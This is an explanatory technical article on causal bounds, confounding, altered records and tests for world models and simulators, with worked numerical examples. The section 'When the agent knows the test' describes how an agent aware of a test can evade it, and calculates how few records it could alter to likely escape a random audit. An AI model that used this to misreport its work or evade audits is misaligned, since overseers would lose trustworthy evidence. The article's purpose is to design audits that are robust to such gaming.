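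Papers define Γ differently, so their values can't always be compared directly. Tan defines Γ by comparing each hidden state with the average, while Namkoong and colleagues compare two hidden states with each other. In the icy-road example, the odds are 1/9 on ice and 9 on dry road, so the second definition gives a value of 81.

Γ also needs adapting when the action is a quantity, such as a speed in kilometres per hour. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives an example of how little the data may then show. In two invented systems, every record satisfies Y = 3X², where X is the action and Y is the outcome. If somebody imposes the action x, the average outcome is 1 − x² in one system and x² + ½ in the other. Zero is therefore the best action in one system and the worst in the other.

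Zhang's bounds use two smoothness limits instead of Γ. One restricts how fast the expected outcome can change as the imposed action changes. The other restricts how fast the probability of each action can change for agents with the same hidden information. The bounds can then cover even speeds that nobody drove. The analyst has to choose both limits in advance, and so still has to justify the numbers.

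### Choosing an action from the intervals

A cautious planner might choose the action with the better worst case. On the icy roads, it would wrongly choose to drive fast, even with the correct Γ, because the worst-case crash rate is 29% for fast driving and 45.5% for slow. Drivers used both speeds equally often, so the same largest weight of 5 multiplies both recorded crash rates and leaves them in the same order.

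The rule can change a decision when agents took one action less often than another. At Γ = 9, the largest weight is 8.2 for an action that agents took in 10% of cases and 1.8 for one they took in 90%, so a cautious planner tends to favour common actions.

Knowing what the agents were trying to do can narrow the bounds further. Drivers slow down when the road looks dangerous, so the slow drivers would probably have crashed at least as often at high speed as the fast drivers did. If so, the crash rate if everyone were made to drive fast is at least the 5.8% recorded for the fast drivers. Likewise, the fast drivers would probably have crashed no more often at low speed than the slow drivers did, so the rate if everyone were made to drive slowly is at most the 9.1% recorded for the slow drivers. Economists call this assumption monotone treatment selection.

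Together with Γ = 9, the assumption gives intervals of 5.8% to 29% for fast driving and 5.1% to 9.1% for slow. The intervals still overlap, but the worst case is now much better for slow driving, so a cautious planner makes the right choice. The assumption has to fit the case. Doctors gave the most intensive treatment to the pneumonia patients at highest risk, so an analyst of those records would have to assume the opposite.

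Hess and colleagues developed a method that learns which treatment to give each patient by optimising the worst case under Tan's model. Their bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower interval is valid under the same assumptions. For outcomes on a scale, the worst case gives the largest weight to the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes (the worst tenth when Γ = 9) and the smallest weight to the rest.

They tested the method on simulated patients and gave it the true Γ. The table shows the improvement over choosing treatments at random. The third column covers an earlier worst-case method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, which also received the true Γ.

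| True Γ | Better of two standard methods | Earlier worst-case method | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Caution slightly worsened results when hidden information was weak and greatly improved them when it was strong. The exact value of Γ also mattered less than the icy-road example might suggest. When the true value was 7, setting Γ to 100 still gave better results than a standard method.

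Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly gave patients aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create a hidden confounder, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. The best treatment rule of those compared came from their method with Γ set to 24. If the four groups were about equal in size, these deletions correspond to a Γ of no more than about 4. So the best setting was far above the actual strength of the confounding, and the researchers could identify it only because the trial was randomised, which ordinary hospital records are not.

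### Several decisions in a row

World models usually have to predict the result of a sequence of actions, and the bounds widen with each action. Suppose a journey has five stretches of road and drivers go fast on each stretch half the time, independently of the others. Only one logged journey in 32 matches a plan of going fast throughout. Manski's interval for the chance of a crash on the journey is 97 percentage points wide, compared with 50 for a single stretch. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) derives bounds for action sequences, which also hold under any hidden confounding, and uses them to look for errors in digital twins.

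Even with a limit on Γ, bias can be large because a hidden variable can influence every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that alone determines the outcome. At each step, the agent is more likely to take action 1 if the coin shows heads. Suppose the probability is 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, which is a Γ of 2 on Tan's scale. Each time the agent takes action 1, the odds that the coin shows heads double. The coin shows heads for 97% of agents who took action 1 five times in a row and 3% of those who never took it, so the actions seem to determine the outcome even though they have no effect on it.

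The researchers conclude that evaluation from records is almost always unreliable if hidden information can affect every decision, but they get useful bounds by assuming that it affects only one. For example, when a patient arrives with suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on things nobody records, such as undiagnosed heart failure. After that, the team may follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements.

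In a simulation of such patients, Namkoong and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The simulated doctors' hidden information had a strength of 5 on the paper's scale, Γ. Under the new bounds, one policy was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, which includes the true value, so the conclusion held. A cruder method, which assigns every record its worst weight at once, could no longer rank the policies at a Γ of 1.75.

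The cruder method is weak because it drops the requirement that the weights average 1. In the icy-road example, it lets every safe fast trip have a weight of 5, which gives an upper limit of 471% for the share of fast trips that end safely. With the requirement, the limit is 96.8%.

Bounds over many steps are also more useful if the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step. An analyst can then bound the result of each step separately and pass the bounds through a model of the dynamics. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, contrasts earthquakes in oil fields, which might reasonably be unrelated from one quarter to the next, with a patient's social and economic circumstances, which seldom change between hospital visits.

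For example, suppose the ice on each stretch of road is unrelated to the ice on the one before. With Γ = 9, the chance of driving one stretch fast without a crash is between 71% and 96.8%. For five stretches, it is between 0.71⁵ and 0.968⁵, or 18% and 85%. The true figure is 31%. The interval is wide, but much narrower than Manski's.

Bruns-Smith tested this approach on four simulated tasks where the new policy was better than the recorded one. A method that bounded each action separately could no longer guarantee the improvement once Γ reached 6 on one task, and before Γ reached 3 on the other three. Bruns-Smith's method also requires an agent's action probabilities to add up to 1 in every hidden state. It guaranteed the improvement on two of the tasks at every setting tested, up to Γ = 10.

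This method can also use a second parameter, Δ, which limits how much the hidden information changes the odds of each result. If ice could at most double the recorded odds of a crash, imposed fast driving would lead to a crash at most 11% of the time, whatever the value of Γ. In the example, however, ice raises those odds nearly elevenfold. Δ helps when an engineer understands the mechanism well enough to defend a value for it, but otherwise it adds another assumption that might be wrong.

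Allowing for hidden variables that persist makes the bounds much wider. Bruns-Smith compared the method with that of Namkoong and colleagues on the same four tasks, with hidden information affecting only the first step. On one task, where the new policy scored −15.7 without confounding, the guaranteed score was −16.0 if the hidden variable was drawn afresh and −64.5 if it might persist. The two methods define Γ differently, which explains part of the gap on two of the tasks. On the other two, including the task with the scores given here, the bounds that allowed for persistence were too wide to use even when both methods had the same Γ.

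*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives bounds for processes that continue indefinitely, but it also assumes that unobserved confounders are drawn afresh at every step. Its intervals would therefore often be too narrow for medical records.

### Planning for the worst case in Atari games

A learner can also apply Manski's reasoning at every step without choosing any Γ. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Their lower bound on the value of action a in situation s is

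Q(s,a) = π(a|s) [r̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) V(s')] + (1 − π(a|s)) [r_min + γ min V].

The first bracket is the usual estimate. In it, r̂ and T̂ are the average reward and the transitions in the recorded cases of action a, V is the value of the best action in the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The second bracket covers the cases in which the demonstrator did something else, on the assumption that action a would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible situation.

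The researchers tested the method on twelve Atari games in which a skilled AI demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for instance, the learner couldn't see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the records than they are.

Each learner trained for a million steps and then played with the partial view. The table shows five of the games. In the last row, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score.

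| Game | Demonstrator | Standard, trained on demonstrations | Standard, trained on its own play | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Chopper Command | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,192 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Average of all 12 games | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

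The worst-case method beat the standard learners in all twelve games and the demonstrator in seven. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator had learned to rely on irrelevant parts of the screen. The standard learner that trained on its own play usually began to improve after about three million steps, so its low scores partly reflect the short training.

The reason the method works so well is less clear. The formula scores an action higher the more often the demonstrator took it, so the learner may come close to copying the demonstrator's most common action in each view. The main comparison doesn't include a learner that simply copies, so it doesn't show how much the bound adds. On the icy roads, where drivers chose both speeds equally often, the formula would still favour fast driving.

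The proof behind the formula also assumes that hidden information is redrawn at every step, but an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. The learner could get new play from the demonstrator throughout training, so the test did not use a fixed log.

### Discarded attempts and altered records

The same reasoning gives bounds when developers have deleted some of the records. In the grasping example, the dataset holds 200 successes from 1,000 attempts. If nobody knows why the other 800 are missing, they may all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate lies between 20% and 100%. If the developers confirm that they kept every success, the missing attempts were all failures and the rate is exactly 20%. In general, if a share k of attempts survives and a share s of the survivors succeeded, then

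ks ≤ success rate ≤ ks + 1 − k.

The formula requires a count of the attempts. Without one, an analyst can instead assume a limit on how strongly the developers favoured successes. Suppose 80% of the surviving records are successes, and a success was between one and five times as likely to survive as a failure. The recorded odds of success are 4, so the true odds are between 0.8 and 4, and the true success rate is between 44% and 80%. This approach fails if the developers deleted every failure, because then no finite limit is correct.

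Estimating a range for the true failure rate from altered records requires a limit on how many entries were changed. Suppose workers report a 4% failure rate for a job, and someone who knew what the records contained altered at most 6% of them. In 100 records with four reported failures, there were really ten failures if six had been changed to successes, and none if all four reported failures were originally successes. The true failure rate is therefore between 0% and 10%, or between 4% and 10% if the workers had a reason to hide failures and none to invent them.

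The person who changed the entries knew what they said, and this affects which way the recorded failure rate should be corrected. If careless typing had reversed up to 6% of the entries at random, most of the reversed entries would be successes, because most jobs succeed. The errors would then have raised the recorded failure rate, and the true rate would be between 0% and 4%. An analyst who treats deliberate concealment as random noise would therefore lower the failure rate when it should be raised.

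The limit also has to apply to the records of the action in question. Suppose a dataset covers 50 actions equally and somebody alters 1% of all the records. If the changes were spread evenly, they would shift each action's recorded failure rate by at most one percentage point. But each action has 2% of the records, so someone who altered the records of a single action could change half of them. A recorded failure rate of 4% for that action would then be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 54%.

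*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Xuezhou Zhang, Yiding Chen, Xiaojin Zhu and Wen Sun, examines how good a policy a learner can find when an adversary may alter a share ε of the records in any way. It proves that in environments where rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, any method can fall short of the best policy by an amount proportional to dε, even if the adversary alters only the rewards. The paper's robust versions of a standard algorithm come close to this limit.

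When the data do not cover every action and situation well, those algorithms need ε as an input, and the paper proves that no method can adapt to an unknown ε. Like Γ, ε has to come from outside the dataset, for example from an audit of some of the records. Poor coverage weakens such guarantees even for uncorrupted data, as Steier notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Real logs may have several of these distortions at once, and their effects can multiply. Suppose drivers on the icy roads also hid crashes on up to 2% of their fast trips. The crash rate among fast trips could then be as high as 7.8%, instead of the recorded 5.8%. With Γ = 9, a hidden crash can have a weight of 5, like a recorded one, so the upper limit on the crash rate under imposed fast driving rises from 29% to 39%.

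## Tests for skewed data and faulty simulators

The icy-road log can't give the crash rate at an imposed speed, but it rules out some values. Manski's bounds put the rate for imposed fast driving between 2.9% and 52.9%, whatever the drivers knew. A simulator that predicts 1% must therefore be wrong. Simulators that predict the correct 21% or the misleading 5.8% would both pass this test.

Cornish and colleagues build a general test on this asymmetry. To certify a simulator, a developer would need a statement that they could confirm from the records and that holds only if the simulator is interventionally correct. No such statement exists if the agents sometimes took actions other than the ones in question. The records from those cases are compatible with different results of the untaken actions, so they can't show that the simulator predicts those results correctly.

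Refuting a simulator is easier, because it takes only one statement that every correct simulator satisfies and that the records can contradict, such as "the predicted crash rate is at least 2.9%".

### Bounds for a course of treatment

Manski's bounds are wide for a long sequence of actions. They also can't cover a group defined partway through, such as patients whose blood pressure is still low after an hour of treatment, because nobody knows which untreated patients would have been in that group. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds that allow for this uncertainty.

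Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital, and a developer wants to simulate a plan of two hours of fluids. Doctors give fluids to 900 of the patients in the first hour, and 300 of the 900 still have low blood pressure afterwards. Doctors continue fluids for a second hour in 270 of these 300 patients, and 216 of the 270 survive. The developer wants to know how many patients with low blood pressure after the first hour would survive under the full plan.

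The method drops the 600 patients whose blood pressure recovered during the first hour of fluids. It keeps the other 300, and also the 100 who never started the plan, since any of them might have belonged to the group. Of these 400 patients, 130 did not follow the plan throughout. The survival rate is 54% (216/400) if all 130 would have died under the plan and 86.5% (346/400) if all would have survived, so a simulator that predicts 95% is wrong.

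In general, let a be the planned actions, Y(a) the outcome under them, and N the number of steps for which the agent's actions matched the plan. Then

E[Y_lo | in range up to step N] ≤ E[Y(a) | in range throughout the plan] ≤ E[Y_up | in range up to step N].

Here "in range" means that the observations meet the developer's condition. Y_lo is the recorded outcome if the agent followed the whole plan and the lowest possible value otherwise. Y_up uses the highest possible value instead. As a share of the possible range, the width of the interval is

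1 − P(agent followed the whole plan | in range up to step N).

In the example, the interval's width is 1 − 270/400, or 32.5 percentage points. If 30 of the 600 recovered patients also had a second hour of fluids, Manski's interval for all 1,000 patients would be 70 percentage points wide, because only 300 of them followed the plan. The two intervals concern different groups, but a narrower interval is more likely to expose a fault.

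Cornish and colleagues prove that these bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions. They also prove, for a simplified case, that the condition can't be an exact value of a continuous reading. For example, a developer can use the records to study patients with blood pressure below 65, but can't learn anything useful from them about patients with a pressure of exactly 64.2.

### Testing a simulator of the human body

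The test procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a small part of the records and use it to choose what to test: an outcome, a sequence of actions and a group of cases.
2. Run the simulator under those actions from starting points in the remaining records, using each starting point at most once.
3. Average the outcome over the simulated runs that meet the condition, and calculate the two bounds from the records.
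4. Work out a margin of error for each figure. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins that are valid for any number of cases, as long as the outcome has known limits.
5. Reject the simulator if its average is outside the bounds by more than the margins allow, after correcting for the number of tests.

Cornish and colleagues applied this to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Their records covered the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. The actions were doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Each had five levels, so doctors had 25 possible actions every hour.

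The researchers used 583 patients to choose 721 combinations of outcome, actions and group. Each combination gave two hypotheses, one for each end of the interval, for a total of 1,442. They tested these on the other 11,094 patients and rejected 85 of the hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of any false rejection. With Manski's bounds, they rejected 22 of 690.

| Quantity | Rejected, new bounds | Rejected, Manski's bounds |
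|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Heart rate | 0 of 162 | 0 of 46 |

The errors for each quantity were in the same direction. For example, Pulse predicted too little chloride and too much sodium. Its developers can use these patterns to start looking for the causes.

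The starting values may explain part of the pattern. In the version tested, users could set a patient's initial heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but Pulse set the initial blood chemistry and skin temperature to default values. All but two of the 85 rejections concern quantities that started at a default. So the test may have detected errors in patients' starting chemistry as well as in their responses to treatment.

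Comparing the simulator's averages directly with the recorded ones would have given different answers from the test. In one group, Pulse's average bicarbonate level was close to the recorded average, yet the test rejected Pulse. In another, the two averages were further apart and Pulse passed. The recorded average covers only patients whose doctors followed the plan, so a correct simulator need not match it.

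### What a pass leaves open

Pulse passed all 162 tests of heart rate, but this is weak evidence that it predicts heart rate well, because a faulty simulator also passes when the bounds are wide or there are few records. The number of rejections also depends on how the margins are calculated. It rose from 85 to 281 when Cornish and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the bootstrap, which estimates margins by resampling the data and is only approximately valid.

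The tests also compared averages after moving any reading outside a central range to the edge of that range, so a simulator that exaggerated only the extreme readings could pass. A pass applies only to the patients and conditions in the records. If the hospital starts admitting different patients, the simulator needs testing again.

Some simulator faults can be found without patient records. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse Physiology Engine* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) varied seven of Pulse's inputs over 1,280 runs, much as *AnyGoal* varied the action in a fixed situation. The calculation failed in 20 runs, all with the male body, and the volume of each breath kept oscillating in about a fifth of runs. Such checks can detect an unstable simulator, but not whether a stable prediction is right.

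A developer might respond by discarding the problem runs and training a world model on the rest. That would itself be a retention rule, and it would skew the training data. The strictest screen kept 144 of 160 runs for a male body with moderate lung injury but only 42 of 160 for a healthy female body. In three of the eight groups, it removed so many runs that Nanini and colleagues could no longer estimate the effect of the oxygen supply. With a looser screen, they found that oxygen supply was the most important influence on blood oxygen in those groups.

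### Traces of deleted records

Other tests look for skew in the records themselves. A rule about which records to keep can show up in the correlations between events. Suppose a delivery firm records, in order, whether the van came on time, whether staff packed the parcel carefully, and whether it arrived intact. Half the vans are on time, and staff pack half the parcels carefully whether or not the van is late. Carefully packed parcels arrive intact 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. The firm then deletes every record with both a late van and a damaged parcel.

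In the remaining records, staff packed carefully 50% of the time when the van was on time and 90% of the time when it was late. Among parcels that arrived intact, the figure is 90% whether the van was on time or late. A reader who saw only the first comparison might conclude that waiting for a late van makes people careful.

A direct cause produces the opposite pattern. If the firm kept every record and late vans damaged parcels, punctuality and packing would be unrelated overall but related among parcels that arrived intact, because a parcel that survived a late van probably had good packing.

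Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, prove that tests of this type can distinguish selection from direct causes, even when there are hidden confounders. The proof assumes that the order of events is known and that several conditions hold on which events affect which. In simulations with 10,000 cases and up to 20 variables, their algorithm identified selection well when these conditions held and less well otherwise.

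They also ran it on the guitar solo from *Hotel California*, where it linked the first and fifth bars by selection. This result is plausible because it fits a well-known chord progression, but there is no record of the composer's actual choices to check it against.

Three of the assumptions are a problem for data from optimising agents. The first is faithfulness, which fails when a good controller cancels the effects of disturbances. Second, the version that allows hidden confounders requires that no event be in more than one confounded pair, so it doesn't cover cases where a patient's frailty influences a whole series of treatments. Third, the selection must depend on at least two recorded events, so the test can detect a filter for success only if at least two recorded events affect success. If the delivery firm deleted all damaged parcels, regardless of the van, punctuality and packing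 would remain unrelated and the test would find nothing.

### Comparing towns or hospitals

You can't tell from one log whether a hidden confounder exists, but you sometimes can by comparing logs from several places. Suppose the trips in the icy-road example come from many towns. In half the towns 80% of trips are on ice, and in the other half 20% are. Drivers everywhere go fast on 10% of icy trips and 90% of dry ones, so the combined log is the same as before, with a crash rate of 5.8% for fast trips.

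The chance that a fast trip ended in a crash varies with the speed of another trip in the same town. If the other trip was slow, the town is more likely to be icy, and the chance is 8.4%. If the other trip was fast, it is 4.2%. In a world where only speed mattered, it would be 5.8% either way.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, turn this into a test. For two cases i and j from the same environment, such as a town or hospital, they check whether

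Tⱼ is independent of Yᵢ given Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ,

where T is the action, Y the outcome and X the recorded background. They prove that, under their assumptions, the independence fails if and only if there is a hidden confounder. The agents' habits or the hidden variable must differ between environments, since identical towns would reveal nothing.

The number of environments matters more than the number of cases in each, because a pair of cases from one town gives only one observation of how towns differ. Repeating the test on new pairs helps. In experiments with data on twin births in different US states, the test detected confounding less often as researchers adjusted for more recorded variables.

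The most demanding assumption is that environments differ in unrelated ways, so that how drivers in a town choose their speed carries no information about how dangerous a given speed is there. But drivers in a town with treacherous bends learn to slow down, and one driver's speed then helps predict whether another crashes, even if nobody has hidden information about a particular trip. Karlsson and Krijthe show that this kind of dependence can cause false alarms. An optimising agent adapts to its surroundings by definition, so its records are likely to trigger them.

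*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), a later version of the test, fits two models in each environment, one for how agents choose and one for how outcomes respond. It then checks whether the two models' coefficients vary together across environments. On data built from the same twin births, it found hidden confounders more often than the earlier test did. A positive result can come from a hidden confounder, agents who adapt to local conditions, or a badly specified model.

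### Checking against a randomised trial

A small experiment can expose a large log. Suppose somebody assigns speeds by coin toss on 400 trips, and 42 of 200 fast trips and 11 of 200 slow ones end in a crash. Fast driving adds 15.5 crashes per 100 trips in this trial, whereas the log shows 3.3 fewer. To see whether chance could explain the difference, an analyst can calculate

z = (estimate from the log − estimate from the trial) / √(variance of the first + variance of the second).

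Here z is about −5.6, and a value beyond ±2 would already be suspicious.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, choose between observational studies by comparing them with a trial. They reject any study that disagrees with the trial about the groups that both cover. For groups missing from the trial, they report an interval that contains the intervals from all the remaining studies. This interval is valid in large samples if at least one study is right about all the groups.

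The researchers tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. They made biased copies of the observational data by selectively removing records, then hid the trial results for some groups and tried to predict them. Across 1,184 such tasks, the method kept the original study 99% of the time. Its intervals were about a fifth as wide as those that spanned all the studies, and contained the trial's estimate slightly more often (45% against 39%). Even intervals from the original study alone contained it only 44% of the time, partly because the trial's own estimates vary by chance.

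The comparison can miss a biased study if the estimates are imprecise, or if the bias affects only groups outside the trial. It can also reject a sound study because the trial's participants respond differently for reasons that neither dataset records.

*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that applies even to a perfect trial. If a test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming that the log's error is small for every kind of trip, it also has at most a 5% chance of confirming this when it is true.

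This happens because any world where the error is small throughout is almost identical to one with a large error in a very narrow range, say at speeds between 81.30 and 81.31 km/h at the start of a trip. No realistic trial will contain enough trips in that range to tell the two apart. The result also applies to Γ, the limit on how strongly hidden information influenced the agents. A trial can show that Γ is at least 3, but not that it is at most 3.

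The theorem allows the error to jump in this way. If an analyst assumes that the error changes smoothly from one kind of case to the next, a trial can also support an upper limit. Fawkes and colleagues develop a method based on that assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for many physical systems, but hidden thresholds, such as the temperature at which a wet road freezes, would violate it.

### Figures bunched below a limit

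When agents gain by staying on one side of a threshold, their records may bunch there, like the Chinese air pollution readings just below the blue-sky limit. Justin McCrary proposed a standard test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008). The analyst sorts the readings into narrow bins, fits a smooth line to the counts on each side of the threshold, and compares the heights of the two lines where they meet it:

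θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

Unmanipulated readings should give a θ near zero. If the lines imply heights of 60 readings per bin just above the limit and 100 just below, θ is ln(60/100), or −0.51. If each height were as uncertain as a single count of that size, the standard error would be about 0.16, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The test assumes that unmanipulated readings have no jump at the threshold. Rounding can break this assumption, since people tend to write 100 rather than 101. The test also requires the manipulation to run mainly in one direction. If a school moves some pupils above a pass mark and as many others below it, the two changes can cancel. A jump doesn't show what the true readings were, so the test can't correct the manipulated ones.

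### A sensor outside the agent's control

A second measurement can detect distortions that leave no suspicious pattern in the records, and sometimes shows how large they are. In the earlier example of workers who concealed failures of action A but not of action B, later breakdowns provide a check. About 2.2% of A's recorded successes broke down the next month, compared with 1% of real successes and 20% of concealed failures. If x is the share of A's recorded successes that are really failures,

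1% × (1 − x) + 20% × x = 2.2%,

so x is about 6%, or 60 of A's 960 recorded successes. Adding these to the 40 recorded failures gives the true failure rate of 10%.

The second sensor doesn't have to be accurate. Breakdowns, for example, are a poor guide to any single job, since most concealed failures don't cause one within the month. But the analyst must know how the sensor relates to the truth, and that relation must not depend on what the agent wants people to believe. Satellite haze readings and night lights met the second condition fairly well because local officials couldn't alter them.

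The method needs a lot of data when sensors are weak, though. In a single batch, A has 21 breakdowns and B has about nine, which is only modest evidence. The method also fails if A's real successes break down more often than B's for an innocent reason, such as heavier use. An analyst could check for this by inspecting some of the successful jobs directly.

A sensor can't correct for polluters behaving better while it is running. Some US stations measured pollution on published dates. A second monitor nearby on the same schedule would have given similar readings, so comparing the two would not have revealed the bias.

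### When the agent knows the test

Most tests of the records look for a particular pattern, so an agent that knows the pattern can avoid producing it. Officials who know about the bunching test can lower all their readings by the same amount, which leaves no jump at the limit. An agent that controls which records survive can delete records in a way that preserves the correlations being tested. If it knows which groups a trial will cover, it can report honestly about those groups and distort its reports about the rest. Passing a test is therefore less informative after the test is published, unless the agent has no control over the evidence.

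The bounds of Cornish and colleagues are partly protected against manipulation by agents. They hold however the agents chose their actions, even if the agents meant to mislead, so an agent can't make a correct simulator fail the test through its choice of actions. It can help a faulty simulator pass by avoiding the actions that would expose the fault, because the bounds then become wider. But the test assumes the records are accurate and complete. An agent that can rewrite or delete them can make a good simulator fail or a bad one pass.

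A test depends least on the agent not knowing how it works when somebody else produces the evidence. In a trial, the organisers can assign the actions and measure the results themselves. An independent sensor is similar, provided the agent can't reach it or predict when it will be on. Random checks also work when the agent knows how the records are chosen. If an agent has altered 5% of its records and an auditor picks 60 at random to measure again, the chance of finding at least one alteration is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

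An agent that knows about the audit still can't tell which records are safe to alter. To have an even chance of escaping detection, it could alter no more than about 1% of them. This works only if the auditor chooses which records to check after the agent has filed them, and can still find out what happened. A parcel may still be in the warehouse a week later, but a skid on an icy road can't be measured afterwards unless an independent sensor was recording at the time.

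## Data collection that removes the bias

An audit can reveal an altered record, but it can't supply the results of actions that nobody took. Developers have to collect data differently to get those results, and the right change depends on where the skew entered. If the skew came from the agents' choices (π), developers can randomise some actions and log the probability of each choice. If somebody discarded records (K), developers can start keeping the failures, or at least count the attempts. If agents misreported results (M), developers need a measurement that the agents can't influence.

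Removing one source of bias doesn't remove the others. Assigning speeds on the icy roads by coin toss would give both speeds an equal share of ice. But if the drivers then hid 60% of their high-speed crashes, the log would show a crash rate of 8.4% for fast driving instead of 21%.

### Randomising actions in a working system

A random choice does not depend on hidden factors, and developers can often add some randomness to a system without interrupting its normal operation. KuaiRand, a dataset from a short-video app, comes from a recommender that occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with one chosen at random from a pool of 7,583.

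Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared videos chosen by a recommender with videos chosen at random, for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a recommended video and 13.3% of a random one. A simulator fitted only to the recommender's choices would therefore greatly overestimate how much people watch of a video imposed on them.

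About a quarter of this gap arose because the recommender showed some videos more often than others. Most of the rest probably reflects how well it matched videos to users. Each video's position in the list may also matter, but the data don't include it. The order of the categories changed less, and seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both sets.

### Weighting by logged probabilities

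The random choice doesn't have to be even. Suppose an automatic controller can detect ice and drives fast on 10% of icy trips and 90% of dry ones, as the human drivers did. It picks each speed at random with those probabilities and logs the probability it used, but not the road surface. Inverse-probability weighting then weights each fast trip by 1 divided by its logged probability. The bounds based on Γ relied on an assumed range for such weights, but here they can be calculated from the log. The 200 crashes on ice count 10 times each and the 90 on dry roads 1.11 times, which gives 2,100 crashes in 10,000 trips, the correct rate of 21%. This works without a record of the road surface because the logged probabilities contain all the information about ice that the controller used.

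Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the general formula for estimating the value of a new policy from N logged cases:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [π_new(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the result. The formula fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, because no record exists to weight. It also works badly if the old policy took the action very rarely. The table shows what happens to the estimate for fast driving, with 10,000 trips, as the controller becomes more careful on ice:

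| Chance of going fast on ice | Expected fast trips on ice | Weight of each | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 21% | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 21% | 4.5 points |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 21% | 14 points |
| 0% | 0 | none | 1% | 0.1 points |

If the chance of driving fast on ice is 0.1%, one extra crash there raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. If the chance is zero, the estimate is very precise but 20 points too low, because the formula in effect sets the crash risk of fast driving on ice to zero.

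A common response to very large weights is to cap them, a technique that *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) calls weight clipping. A cap of 100 would reduce the standard error in the third row from 14 points to 1.4, but the average estimate would fall to 3%. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards whatever the old policy did.

It is better to choose good probabilities before collecting the data. If developers know which policy they want to evaluate and roughly how often each action succeeds, Douglas and colleagues prove that they should take each action with a probability proportional to

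π_new(a|x) √μ(a,x),

where μ is the action's success rate. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from uniformly random choices. But if developers know neither the policy nor the success rates, uniform choice has the smallest worst-case error. A world model may have to evaluate policies that nobody has designed yet, so its developers are often closer to this second situation.

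People can't log the probabilities behind their own choices, but developers can still label each record by who or what chose the action. Hansen and Wang (2026) did this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, storing data from random actions, expert policies, curiosity-driven exploration and human players separately. Such labels let a developer treat an expert's informed choice and a random one as different kinds of evidence, though they don't remove hidden confounding.

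### Choosing which actions to try

Random actions are an inefficient way to learn complicated tasks. A robot that moves its arm at random seldom touches the object it is supposed to push. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model can learn from a dataset by the data's conditional mutual information, I(A; S' | S), which is how much knowing the action helps to predict the next state when the current state is already known.

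Suppose each of two actions always produces the same result, and the two results differ. If agents use both actions equally often, knowing the action provides one bit of information about the result. If they use one of them 99% of the time, it provides only 0.08 bits on average. Bateman and colleagues prove that this average information limits how much knowing the action can improve a model's predictions when the test cases have the same distribution as the data.

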